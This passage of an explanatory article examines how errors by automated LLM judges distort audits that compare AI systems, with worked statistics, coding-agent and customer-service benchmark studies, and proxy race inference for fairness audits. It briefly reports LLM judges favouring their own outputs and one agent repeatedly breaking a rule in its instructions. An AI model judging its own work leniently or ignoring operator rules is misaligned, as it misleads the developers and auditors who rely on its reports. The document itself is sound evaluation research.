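Specificity has to be very close to perfect for this to work on rare outcomes. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations in which the true odds ratio for infection after vaccination was as low as 0.1. With perfect specificity and equally imperfect sensitivity in both groups, the median estimate was only 1% to 3% too high. With a specificity of 0.99, it was 8% to 38% too high, which makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. (Sensitivity also differed between the groups at both ends of that second range, so false positives don't account for all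 of its width.)

### When an audit finds no difference

An inaccurate judge with the same error rates for every system makes the systems look more alike than they are. This is a problem in safety work, where developers often hope to find "no significant difference".

The table shows how labelling errors affect an audit of systems A and B at the usual 5% significance level. The third row uses the error rates that MLCommons published for its jailbreak judge.

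| Labels | Expected gap | Responses needed per system for an 80% chance of detecting it | Chance of detecting it with 200 per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 points | about 200 | 80% |
| Running example (J = 0.75) | 7.5 points | about 380 | 53% |
| MLCommons error rates (J ≈ 0.46) | 4.6 points | about 1,860 | 15% |

With the last judge and 200 responses per system, the auditor would fail to find a significant difference about 85% of the time, even though one system is twice as harmful as the other. Most of the loss of statistical power comes from the smaller gap between the flagged rates, and the rest comes from false positives, which push both rates towards 50%, where sampling noise is largest.

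Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues called the effect of low sensitivity and specificity on statistical power "catastrophic" in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology* (1980). Van Smeden and colleagues note that a study with unreliable measurements may need 50 times as many observations to make up for the lost precision. Even then, the estimated gap would be too small on average.

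When both systems attempt the same tasks, Li expresses the loss of statistical power using ρ, the correlation across tasks between the difference in the two systems' true outcomes and the difference in the judge's two verdicts. If the judge's verdicts shrink every real difference in the same proportion, a test on N judged tasks has about the power of a test on N × ρ² tasks with reference labels. With a correlation of 0.5, 400 judged tasks give about the same power as 100 tasks with reference labels.

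Release rules based on flagged rates are also looser than they appear, even when the sample is enormous, and a worse judge makes them looser still. Suppose a developer will ship a new version as long as its flagged rate is no more than 2 points above the old one's. With the judge from the running example, that rule permits a real increase of 2.7 points, and with the MLCommons error rates it permits 4.4.

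Findings that two systems differ are more reliable, and a significant difference in flagged rates is still evidence of a difference in true rates. If two systems have the same true rate, their expected flagged rates are also the same, so the judge's errors do not make a significance test produce more false positives.

A gap that shows up despite a noisy judge is not more trustworthy for that reason, as Greenland and Gustafson (2006) argue in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*. Suppose the auditor labels 200 responses from each system and finds flagged rates of 12.5% for A and 20% for B. The gap is 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 14.7. Dividing by J to undo the shrinkage raises the estimate to 10 points but also widens the interval, which now runs from 0.4 to 19.6. The estimate and its uncertainty grow by the same factor,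 so the evidence that B is worse than A is exactly as strong as before.

### Exceptions to the rule of thumb

The proof has become a rule of thumb that non-differential error always biases a result towards no difference. Official guidance still teaches the rule, with caveats. The European Union's food safety agency (EFSA) adds "with some exceptions" in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026) say in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* that such error biases estimates towards no difference on average, but they also list exceptions.

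Several of these exceptions are common in AI audits. The proof assumes that the judge uses two labels, that the auditor knows which system produced each response, and that no other variable in the comparison is measured with error. Each assumption can fail even when the judge treats both systems identically.

In a hypothetical audit, a judge gives each response one of three labels: harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. It labels all harmless and mild responses correctly, but labels 40% of severe responses as mild, whichever system wrote them. Each system produces 1,000 responses.

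| | A, true | B, true | A, judged | B, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 800 | 720 | 800 | 720 |
| Mild | 100 | 80 | 140 | 160 |
| Severe | 100 | 200 | 60 | 120 |

B actually gives 20 fewer mildly harmful responses than A, but the judge reports 20 more. The gap in severe responses shrinks from 100 to 60, as the rule predicts, but the judge labels 40 of A's severe responses and 80 of B's as mild. If "mild" is the positive label and everything else is negative, the false positive rate is 40/900 (4.4%) for A and 80/920 (8.7%) for B. The error is therefore non-differential across the three labels but becomes differential when the auditor compares the mild category with everything else. Reporting all harmful responses together would avoid the problem here, since this judge never confuses harmless responses with harmful ones.

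Epidemiologists see this problem more often with levels of exposure than with grades of outcome. *Information bias*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), warns that studies with low, medium and high exposure groups tend to overstate the risk in the middle group and understate it in the highest. Under some conditions, the trend across the groups can reverse.

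Errors in a variable that the auditor uses for adjustment can create a difference out of nothing. Imagine two chatbots that behave identically: each gives harmful responses to 20% of difficult prompts and 5% of easy ones. Chatbot A's users send 800 difficult prompts and 200 easy ones, and chatbot B's users send the reverse. The raw harm rates are 17% and 8%, purely because of the prompts. The auditor sensibly decides to compare the chatbots within each type of prompt, using a classifier that sorts prompts correctly 80% of the time for both. Even with perfect labels for harm, the results are:

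| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled difficult | 19.1% | 12.5% | 6.6 points |
| Prompts labelled easy | 12.5% | 5.9% | 6.6 points |

The adjustment removed only about a quarter of the spurious 9-point gap. Van Smeden and colleagues call this residual confounding, and it can push an estimate in either direction. The auditor might well falsely report that A is more harmful "after controlling for prompt difficulty".

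These errors can also distort comparisons of how well a safeguard works on different topics. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of harmful responses on two topics, from 40% to 20% on the first and from 2% to 1% on the second. The judge in the running example would show a fall from 35% to 20% on the first topic, a 43% reduction, and from 6.5% to 5.75% on the second, a 12% reduction. An auditor could easily conclude that the safeguard hardly works on the second topic. The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity throughout and understates both reductions, as the rule predicts, but the difference between them is an artefact of its errors.

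Another exception is dependence between errors in two labels, which can arise when one model labels both the group and the outcome.

Van Smeden and colleagues point out that random error in a continuous outcome can cause no bias. If a judge scores harm from 0 to 100 and its errors average zero at every true level of harm, the difference between two systems' mean scores will be right on average. Turning the scores into flags with a cutoff reintroduces misclassification, which is often differential because responses near the cutoff are the easiest to mislabel and one system may produce more of them.

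### A single audit can still overstate the gap

Even where none of these exceptions applies, a study that is "biased towards the null" can still produce a result that is too large. Bias is the average error over many imagined repetitions of a study, and the random error in a single study can be large enough to outweigh it. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) argue in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that researchers routinely confuse this bias with the error in a particular result.

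One simulation ran 10,000 trials for each of 144 combinations of settings. Each trial was a study of 10,000 people, in which either half or a tenth had been exposed to some risk. In one combination, half the people were exposed, exposure raised the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%, and exposure was classified with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. The average estimate of the risk ratio was 1.28, below the true 1.5, as predicted by the rule that errors that are the same in every group bias estimates toward no effect. But 19% of the trials gave an estimate above 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1, which would suggest that exposure was protective.

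How often a trial overstates the ratio depends heavily on the amount of data. When the disease was ten times as common, with everything else unchanged, the average estimate barely changed, but almost none of the trials overstated the ratio. Jurek and colleagues conclude that, unless the confidence interval is very narrow, a researcher can say only that the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

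Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don’t Always Go as Expected*, trace part of the confusion to the word "same". Non-differential error means that the probability of a mistake is the same in each group, but the number of mistakes can still differ by chance. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 might catch 84 of one system's 100 harmful responses and 76 of another's. Their simulations compared each estimate with the one that correct labels would have given in the same study. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and perfect specificity, the mislabelled data gave the larger estimate in 46% of the studies, though mostly by a small amount. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the figure was 4%, because false positives introduced a bias that chance seldom overcame.

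Both sets of simulations put the errors in the exposure, which corresponds to the group label in an audit, but the distinction between bias and luck also applies when a judge labels the outcome. With the judge in the running example and 200 responses from each of systems A and B, the measured gap would average 7.5 points over many audits. About a quarter of those audits would still report a gap larger than the true 10 points, and about 2% would rank the systems in the wrong order. With 2,000 responses from each system, fewer than 2% would report a gap larger than 10 points.

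Selective reporting makes overstatement much more likely. In a small audit with 100 responses from each system and the MLCommons error rates, the gap between flagged rates has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. The true gap is only 10 points, so every significant result in favour of the safer system exaggerates the difference. People who hear only about significant results will therefore overestimate the gap, even though the judge's errors shrink the average measured gap to less than half the true one.

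### Nearly equal error rates are not enough

The proof also requires the two systems to have exactly the same error rates. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (Jurek et al., 2008) gives examples in which the error rates are only approximately equal and the bias is away from the null.

Small discrepancies matter most when the systems are close. Suppose that the true rates are 10% and 12%, and that the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on both. With a false positive rate of 5% on both, the 2-point gap shrinks to 1.5. The results change quickly if the judge is slightly stricter or more lenient with the second system:

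| False positive rate on the second system | Its flagged rate | Gap from the first system's 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.2% | −0.3 points |
| 4% | 13.1% | +0.6 points |
| 5% | 14.0% | +1.5 points |
| 6% | 14.9% | +2.4 points |

One extra percentage point of false positives for one system is enough to make an audit overstate a difference between systems that it would otherwise understate. An auditor would struggle to rule this out by checking the judge, because detecting the difference between false positive rates of 5% and 6% with 80% power takes about 8,200 hand-labelled harmless responses from each system.

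The 2008 paper advises researchers not to assume that error rates are exactly equal across groups unless this follows logically from the facts of the situation. It might follow if the systems can answer only "approve" or "deny" and the judge sees only that word. Hiding the systems' names from the judge is not enough, because the judge still reads the responses, and two chatbots rarely write in the same way.

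### The same judge on different successes

Even a judge that treats every system identically on every task can distort a comparison. Li distinguishes two meanings of "non-differential" error. Error is *conditionally* non-differential if, for any given task and true outcome, the judge is equally likely to pass the output whichever system produced it. Error is *marginally* non-differential if the judge's overall sensitivity and specificity, across all the tasks, are the same for both systems. The attenuation proof relies on the marginal condition, which can fail even when the conditional one holds.

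An example with two tasks shows why. Success is the positive label here, as it usually is for agents. The old version of an agent solves only task 1 and the new version solves only task 2, so each has a true success rate of 50%. Task 1 is easy to judge, so the judge passes a correct solution with probability 0.95 and an incorrect one with probability 0.05. Task 2 is harder to judge because correct and incorrect solutions look alike, and the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30.

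| | Old version | Chance that the judge passes it | New version | Chance that the judge passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | solves it | 0.95 | fails | 0.05 |
| Task 2 | fails | 0.30 | solves it | 0.60 |
| Average | 50% true success | 62.5% | 50% true success | 32.5% |

The new version appears to be 30 points worse than the old one, although the two are equally good and the judge would give a solution the same verdict whichever version produced it. But the judge's overall sensitivity is 0.95 for the old version and 0.60 for the new one, because the new version succeeds only on the task where success is hard to recognise.

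Li proves the general result. If the judge is conditionally non-differential, tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the expected gap, because the judge treats the two outputs alike. Only the tasks that the new version gains or loses count, and each counts in proportion to the judge's J on that task:

expected gap = (gained tasks × average J on them − lost tasks × average J on them) / all tasks

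Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the new version solves 12 that the old version failed and fails 8 that the old version solved. The 12 are hard to judge (J = 0.3) and the 8 are easy to judge (J = 0.9). The new version's true success rate is 4 points higher, but the expected measured gap is (12 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.9)/100 = −0.036, which makes it look 3.6 points worse.

When the judge is equally good on the gained and the lost tasks, the measured gap keeps its sign but is multiplied by the judge's J on the tasks where the versions differ. That J can be very different from the judge's average J. For example, if J is 0.9 on the 80 tasks where the versions agree and 0.3 on the 20 where they differ, the average is 0.78. A real improvement of 10 points would then show up as 3 points, not the 7.8 that the average implies.

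Safety audits have the same problem if systems fail in different ways. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful responses 10% of the time, but one gives blatantly dangerous instructions, which the judge catches 95% of the time, and the other gives subtly wrong medical advice, which it catches half the time. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of each chatbot's harmless responses, it flags 14% of all responses from the first and 9.5% from the second. Giving both chatbots the same prompts does not help, because they still fail in different ways.

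A judge might be too lenient with one system on some tasks and too strict with it on others, yet have the same overall sensitivity and specificity for that system as for the other. The error is then marginally but not conditionally non-differential, so the attenuation result holds for the overall comparison but not for comparisons on particular tasks. An auditor could not count on the errors balancing out in this way, and Li's tests on coding and customer-service agents rejected conditional non-differential error for every judge in the main analyses.

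## Errors that differ between the groups compared

Differential error, in which the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the groups compared, can create a gap between two identical systems.

Suppose that systems A and B both give harmful responses 10% of the time. The judge from the running example has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both systems. Its specificity is 0.95 on A, as before, but only 0.90 on B, perhaps because B tends to explain at length why a request is dangerous before refusing it, and the judge misclassifies some of these explanations as harmful instructions.

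| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless responses flagged (of 900) | 45 | 90 |
| Flagged rate | 12.5% | 17.0% |

B looks 4.5 points more harmful than A, but the whole gap comes from the judge's errors. With 1,000 responses from each system, about 80% of such audits would find a significant difference, compared with 5% if the judge's error rates were the same for both systems. Having the judge label more responses makes a false finding more likely, and with 5,000 from each system it is almost certain. The auditor would need to hand-label about 430 harmless responses from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in specificity.

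### Shrinkage and the differential part

The error in a comparison has two parts. Imagine first that the judge made the same errors on B as it does on A. The gap between the flagged rates would then be J times the true gap, as in the attenuation proof. Whatever is left over is the difference between B's actual flagged rate and the one it would have had with A's error rates:

difference in flagged rates (B − A) = J on A × difference in true rates + differential part

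differential part = (sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) × true rate of B + (false positive rate on B − false positive rate on A) × (1 − true rate of B)

In the example, the true gap is zero and the sensitivities are equal, so only the last term remains, which is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5 points. Li states this decomposition for an old and a new version of an agent and credits it to Bross and to a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues. Using B as the baseline instead of A would divide the error slightly differently between the two parts but would not change the total.

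The measured gap has the wrong sign if the differential part has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in size than J times that gap. If B's true rate were 6% instead of 10%, B would be safer by 4 points. Shrinkage would reduce this to 3 points in B's favour, but the differential part would be 4.7 points against it, so B would look 1.7 points worse. B would look safer under this judge's labels only if its true rate were below 3.6%, about a third of A's.

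Shrinkage has little effect on the measured difference between two systems when their true rates are close, but classifier error rates that differ between the systems can distort it by any amount. The true rate determines which kind of error matters more. At a true rate of 10%, a 5-point difference in false positive rates changes the measured difference by 4.5 points, while a 5-point difference in sensitivity changes it by only half a point. Sensitivity matters more for an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks, if success is the positive label.

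The differential part can also have the same sign as the true gap. If B's true rate were 20%, the true gap would be 10 points but the measured gap would be 11.5, because the extra false positives on B would add more than the shrinkage removes. A judge can therefore rank two systems correctly partly because it is biased against the worse one.

### Equal accuracy is not enough

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots are equally vulnerable and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it scores the first at 46% and the second at 60%. These figures imply that the judge is more likely to flag the second chatbot's responses, whether or not they are harmful. It flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones from the first chatbot, and 90% and 30% from the second. J is 0.60 for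 both, so comparing J would not reveal the problem either.

Errors can distort a comparison much more than in this example. Two chatbots with a true rate of 50% would score 30% and 70% if a judge with 80% accuracy on each made only misses on one and only false positives on the other. In general, the false gap between two equally harmful systems can be as large as twice the judge's error rate, provided the true rate is high enough to allow that many misses. A judge with 95% accuracy on both systems could produce a false gap of 10 points.

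Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often rest on this kind of unchecked assumption. They cite an earlier study which reported that two of its judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that error on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. If both judges measured the same property with non-differential error and a positive J, they should rank the models in the same order. So unless the reversal is due to chance, at least one judge had differential error or the two used different definitions of success.

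They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, which they say such studies rarely do. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that safety judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the responses.

### One judge across several prompts

The groups compared can also be different prompts given to the same models. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) asked six models 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions. Some prompts neutrally asked for an answer or a second look, while others put pressure on the model, for example by insisting that an invented film was real. The study measured whether the model made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. An automatic judge labelled the responses with fixed rules and passed ambiguous ones to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.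 Another language model, Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference labels.

In a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 from each condition, the judge had an F1 of 0.916 and its labels matched the reference 92.4% of the time. But its false positive rate was 2.6% in one condition (1 of 38 negative responses) and 33.3% in another (7 of 21). These counts are small, and a test across all six conditions did not reject the hypothesis that the rates were equal (p = 0.105). Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions would take about 292 negative responses in each.

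A second sample provides better evidence. It contains 1,200 responses, one for each of 300 pairs of model and question under each of four prompts. The reference rater and a second language model, MiniMax M3, each labelled all the responses, so Crayton could calculate the same differences from the judge's labels and from each rater's. The neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. The "certainty" prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The "confidence" prompt added that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The "assume" prompt told the model to take the thing's existence for granted and answer directly.

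| Difference in unsupported claims (points) | Judge | Reference rater (95% interval) | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty − neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence − neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence − assume | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The judge overstated the first difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), and both raters put the difference at 2.3. A researcher who trusted the F1 score would have reported that expressing confidence in a model makes it invent more, although the reference labels do not establish any effect. The other two differences had the same sign under the judge and the raters. The judge appears to overstate the second difference, but this depends on the choice of rater, because the second rater's figure is close to the judge's.

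Crayton traces the distortion to each condition's signed error, which is the share of responses that are false positives minus the share that are misses. The measured difference between two conditions is wrong by the difference between their signed errors. Systems A and B above have signed errors of 2.5 and 7 points, so the measured difference between them is off by 4.5 points.

The study's main weakness is that no person labelled anything. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of the 1,200 labels, but two language models can agree and both be wrong, and changing only seven of the reference rater's 600 labels would reduce the 2.3-point difference to zero. The two samples also tell us less about each other than they seem to. The conditions with the highest and lowest false positive rates do not appear in the second sample, and the certainty prompt does not appear in the first. (A third sample,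 chosen to contain difficult cases, made the judge look much worse, with an F1 of 0.669.)

### Successive versions of coding agents

Li avoids a language-model reference by using tasks that software can check. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent submits a patch (a change to the code), and the project's own tests determine whether it solves the problem. Li asked language models to judge the patches that 35 public submissions had produced for 250 of these problems. All 35 used the same simple software for running an agent, but with different models and settings. The judges saw the problem and the patch, but not the test results or the agent's name.

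Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive model versions to compare, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges completed the task: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through because of an outage, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

A false positive here is a failed patch that the judge accepts. Gemini accepted 66% of the median agent's failed patches, but the rate ranged from 7.5% to 95% across agents.

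Across the 60 comparisons (three judges and 20 pairs), the differential part was statistically detectable in 32 after correcting for multiple testing. To check whether this came only from agents solving different problems, Li simulated judges that treated all agents alike when the problem and outcome were the same. Those judges produced a detectable differential part in about 1% of comparisons.

The measured gap between versions was wrong by 3.8 points on average and by up to 11.6, which is large given that half of the true differences were below five points. The errors tended to favour the newer version. On average, differential error added 6.8 points to its apparent gain and shrinkage removed about 4, so the judges overstated the improvement by 2.8 points.

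These results are the best available evidence that differential error affects decisions developers actually make. However, the tests are also imperfect, and a judge that can run the code or read the agent's whole working record may do better. Other researchers cannot yet repeat the analysis because the individual verdicts and the code are not public.

### Preference for a judge's own outputs

Developers often use a model to judge answers that include its own, and many researchers have reported that models favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this bias in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had twelve models answer tasks that software can check and then judge whether each answer met specific requirements. They divided each judge's false positive rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models,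 so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

On a coding benchmark with 5,685 tests, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own. This ratio was by far the highest of any judge. GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, had a ratio of 6, while several judges had ratios close to 1. On an instruction-following benchmark, almost all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points, although the reference there was a majority vote of other language models.

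A judge can have a high ratio without favouring itself. Suppose that it wrongly passes 40% of bad answers to problems it cannot solve and 5% of bad answers to problems it can, whichever model wrote them. All its own bad answers are to problems it cannot solve, so its false positive rate on them is 40%. If another model's bad answers are split evenly between the two kinds of problem, the rate on those is 22.5%, and the ratio is about 1.8.

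Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation. They had LLM judges choose between a better and a worse answer. When the worse answer was the judge's own, the researchers replaced it with another model's equally unsuccessful answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The rest came from judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

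The remaining effect was concentrated in certain models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the excess was 0.3 points. Roytburg and colleagues used mostly older models, and language models supplied the reference labels for the subjective tasks. Pombal and colleagues say that their finding holds after controlling for difficulty, but the ratios above pool each model's failures across different problems, so difficulty may account for part of them.

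The evidence shows that some judges prefer their own outputs, but simple measurements exaggerate how much. In Li's results on a benchmark of web agents, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. In an audit, a judge that is lenient because it cannot solve the problem distorts a comparison just as much as one that is lenient because it recognises its own writing. The cause still affects the remedy, because replacing the judge with an unrelated model will not help if that model fails on the same problems.

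### Length, style and wording

Judges tend to give longer answers better marks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on one dataset and 1.7 to 3 places higher in simulated multi-turn conversations. The study compared answers to the same question marked by the same judge, and accounted for which model wrote each answer. These results do not establish that the judges were wrong, because a longer medical answer may be more complete.

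*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by length and measured four judges' accuracy in each group against reference labels. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets, but on another some judges did better with longer outputs. An auditor therefore cannot assume in advance whether a judge will be more or less accurate on longer outputs.

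It is less clear that response length distorts safety audits in particular. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a finding that measured attack success falls as responses get longer. They consider judge error a plausible reason, because adding text to the end of a harmful response should not make it harmless. But *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested judges that compare the safety of two responses and found that verbosity had minimal effect.

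Formatting can also affect verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style biases of 0.10 to 0.76 before any mitigation and warns that they could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown, the markup for headings and bullet points. Bias towards long answers varied between model families, so a fix that works for one provider's judge may fail for another's. The study did not show that these biases create false differences between systems in a safety audit, though they plausibly could.

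Changing a judge's prompt can shift the balance of its errors with little change in its accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges on an accuracy-classification task, using prompts with different amounts of detail. With the basic prompt, the judges were right 96.6% of the time, and 81% of their 406 errors were lenient. With a long prompt containing examples, they were right 96.0% of the time, but 52% of their 475 errors were lenient. These counts imply that the judges overstated the pass rate by about 2.1 points with the basic prompt and by only 0.2 with the long one. An auditor who switched prompts between two versions of a system would see a false change of nearly 2 points.

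### More capable systems make more convincing mistakes

The judges in Li's study accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents. To control for problem difficulty, Li compared each agent's failures with other agents' failures on the same problem. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this measure of false acceptance averaged 0.82 across the three judges. False acceptance was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted stronger agents' successful patches more often, but by a smaller margin, so J fell as capability rose.

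A 20-point difference in false acceptance matters even for an agent that seldom fails. If the agent fails on 30% of tasks, the difference adds 6 points to its measured success rate. An auditor counting failures would miss the most failures in the most capable system.

Li later found the same pattern in eight submissions built with different software, OpenHands, where the average correlation was 0.94. This is a useful check, but it used the same 250 problems and judges. The submissions also differed in ways other than capability, such as computing budget and date.

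Faulty tests that rejected correct patches do not seem to explain the difference between strong and weak agents. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample with the project's own solution in view. It disputed 23% of the failures that most judges had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. The agents also cannot have persuaded the judges with their messages, because the judges saw only the patches. When Li added the agents' closing messages in a randomised experiment, average false acceptance changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was significant.

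A more likely reason is that capable models make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge that misreads a problem the same way the agent does would naturally accept the agent's patch. Li did not test this explanation, though it fits the pattern. The association between capability and false acceptance is well supported for coding agents, but its cause is still uncertain.

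### A reversed nine-point gap

The clearest reversal in Li's data is in the customer-service tests from τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from airline or retail customers and succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time and GPT-4o 62.0%, a gap of about nine points. Three judges ranked the agents correctly but exaggerated the gap, to between 11 and 21 points. Another judge, GPT-6 Sol, reversed the order and rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better, with an interval of 11.8 to 24.1.

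GPT-6 Sol's J on these conversations was only 0.11, so shrinkage alone would have reduced the nine-point gap to about one point. A differential part larger than that in the opposite direction was enough to reverse the gap, and the actual differential part was about 19 points.

Much of it probably came from a rule in the agents' instructions against using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o. The database check doesn't cover the rule, but the judge was prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about a third of its explanations. It also rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations, but never cited the rule in explaining those rejections.

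Whether this was an error depends on what the audit is meant to measure. If the developer cares about following every rule, GPT-6 Sol may have been right, and the database check is the poor measure. Either way, the two definitions of success differed, and one agent's habit made that mismatch appear as a difference between agents.

### Rankings and close pairs

Many users of automated judges care only about how the systems rank, and Li's findings on this are fairly reassuring. Each judge's ranking of the 35 coding agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking from the tests, which means that each judge put roughly 86% to 90% of the pairs of agents in the same order as the tests did.

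One reason is that the agents' success rates varied widely, from 20% to 78%. The capability pattern also helps, because overrating strong agents moves them up the ranking, where they belong. Of the 60 comparisons between successive versions, 11 had the wrong sign, no more than Li's simulated even-handed judges produced. In none of the 60 did a significant difference become significant in the opposite direction. On the web-agent benchmark, judges mostly failed to detect real differences.

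But a developer deciding whether to release a new version usually compares two systems that rank close together. For 11 of the 20 pairs, the tests could not establish an improvement. With three judges, that gives 33 comparisons, and in eight of them the judge's labels alone showed a significant improvement. Some of those improvements may be real, since the tests gave positive point estimates for six of the eight, but the judges' labels made them look far more certain than the tests did.

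In one pair, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate after its settings and surrounding software were changed, with an interval of −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini's labels showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, both statistically significant. The developer would have had no warning of either result from a correlation of 0.79 across 35 agents.

Using several judges helps if they are biased in different directions. On the customer-service tasks, requiring three of four judges to accept a conversation cut the error in the retail comparison to 0.5 points. On the coding tasks, all the judges favoured stronger agents, and the errors of a majority vote still differed detectably between the two agents in 11 of the 20 pairs. Pombal and colleagues similarly found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating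 it.

An auditor also cannot safely correct both systems with error rates measured on only one of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that comparisons are more fragile than single rates because the correction may fit one model better than the other. In the example with systems A and B, correcting both flagged rates with A's error rates would give 10% for A and 16% for B, which widens the false gap from 4.5 to 6 percentage points.

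## Audits in which group membership is itself inferred

An auditor checking whether a lender's model treats Black and white applicants alike often has no record of anyone's race and has to infer it, whereas an auditor comparing two chatbots knows which one wrote each response. The inferred race is another label with errors, and these errors distort the measured disparity differently from errors in the outcome.

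Data on group membership are often missing for legal reasons. In the United States, lenders are not allowed to collect the race and ethnicity of applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Mortgages are an exception. Health insurers lack this information for most of their members, partly because it is expensive to collect and partly because people fear what an insurer might do with it.

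### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The best-known substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of figures from the US census. One gives the racial make-up of the people who have each surname. The other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each area. For every group, BISG multiplies the two:

probability of race given surname and area ∝ probability of race given surname × share of that race living in the area

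It then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with this surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73%. A later version of this method, BIFSG, also multiplies by a figure for the first name.

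The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this may not hold, because relatives with the same surname often live near each other.

Regulators have relied on these methods anyway. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans. The case ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013, and there was a long argument about whether inferred race could support a penalty of that size. According to Xin and colleagues, a draft rule that Colorado published in September 2023 would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race with BIFSG every year and test whether decisions and premiums differed by race. New York State's financial regulator told insurers in July 2024 that they could use group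 membership "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies", but did not prescribe a method.

### How much a wrong group label shrinks a disparity

Suppose a lender rejects 30% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor knows every decision but has to infer who belongs to the minority, using a label whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85. Assume for now that the label's errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions.

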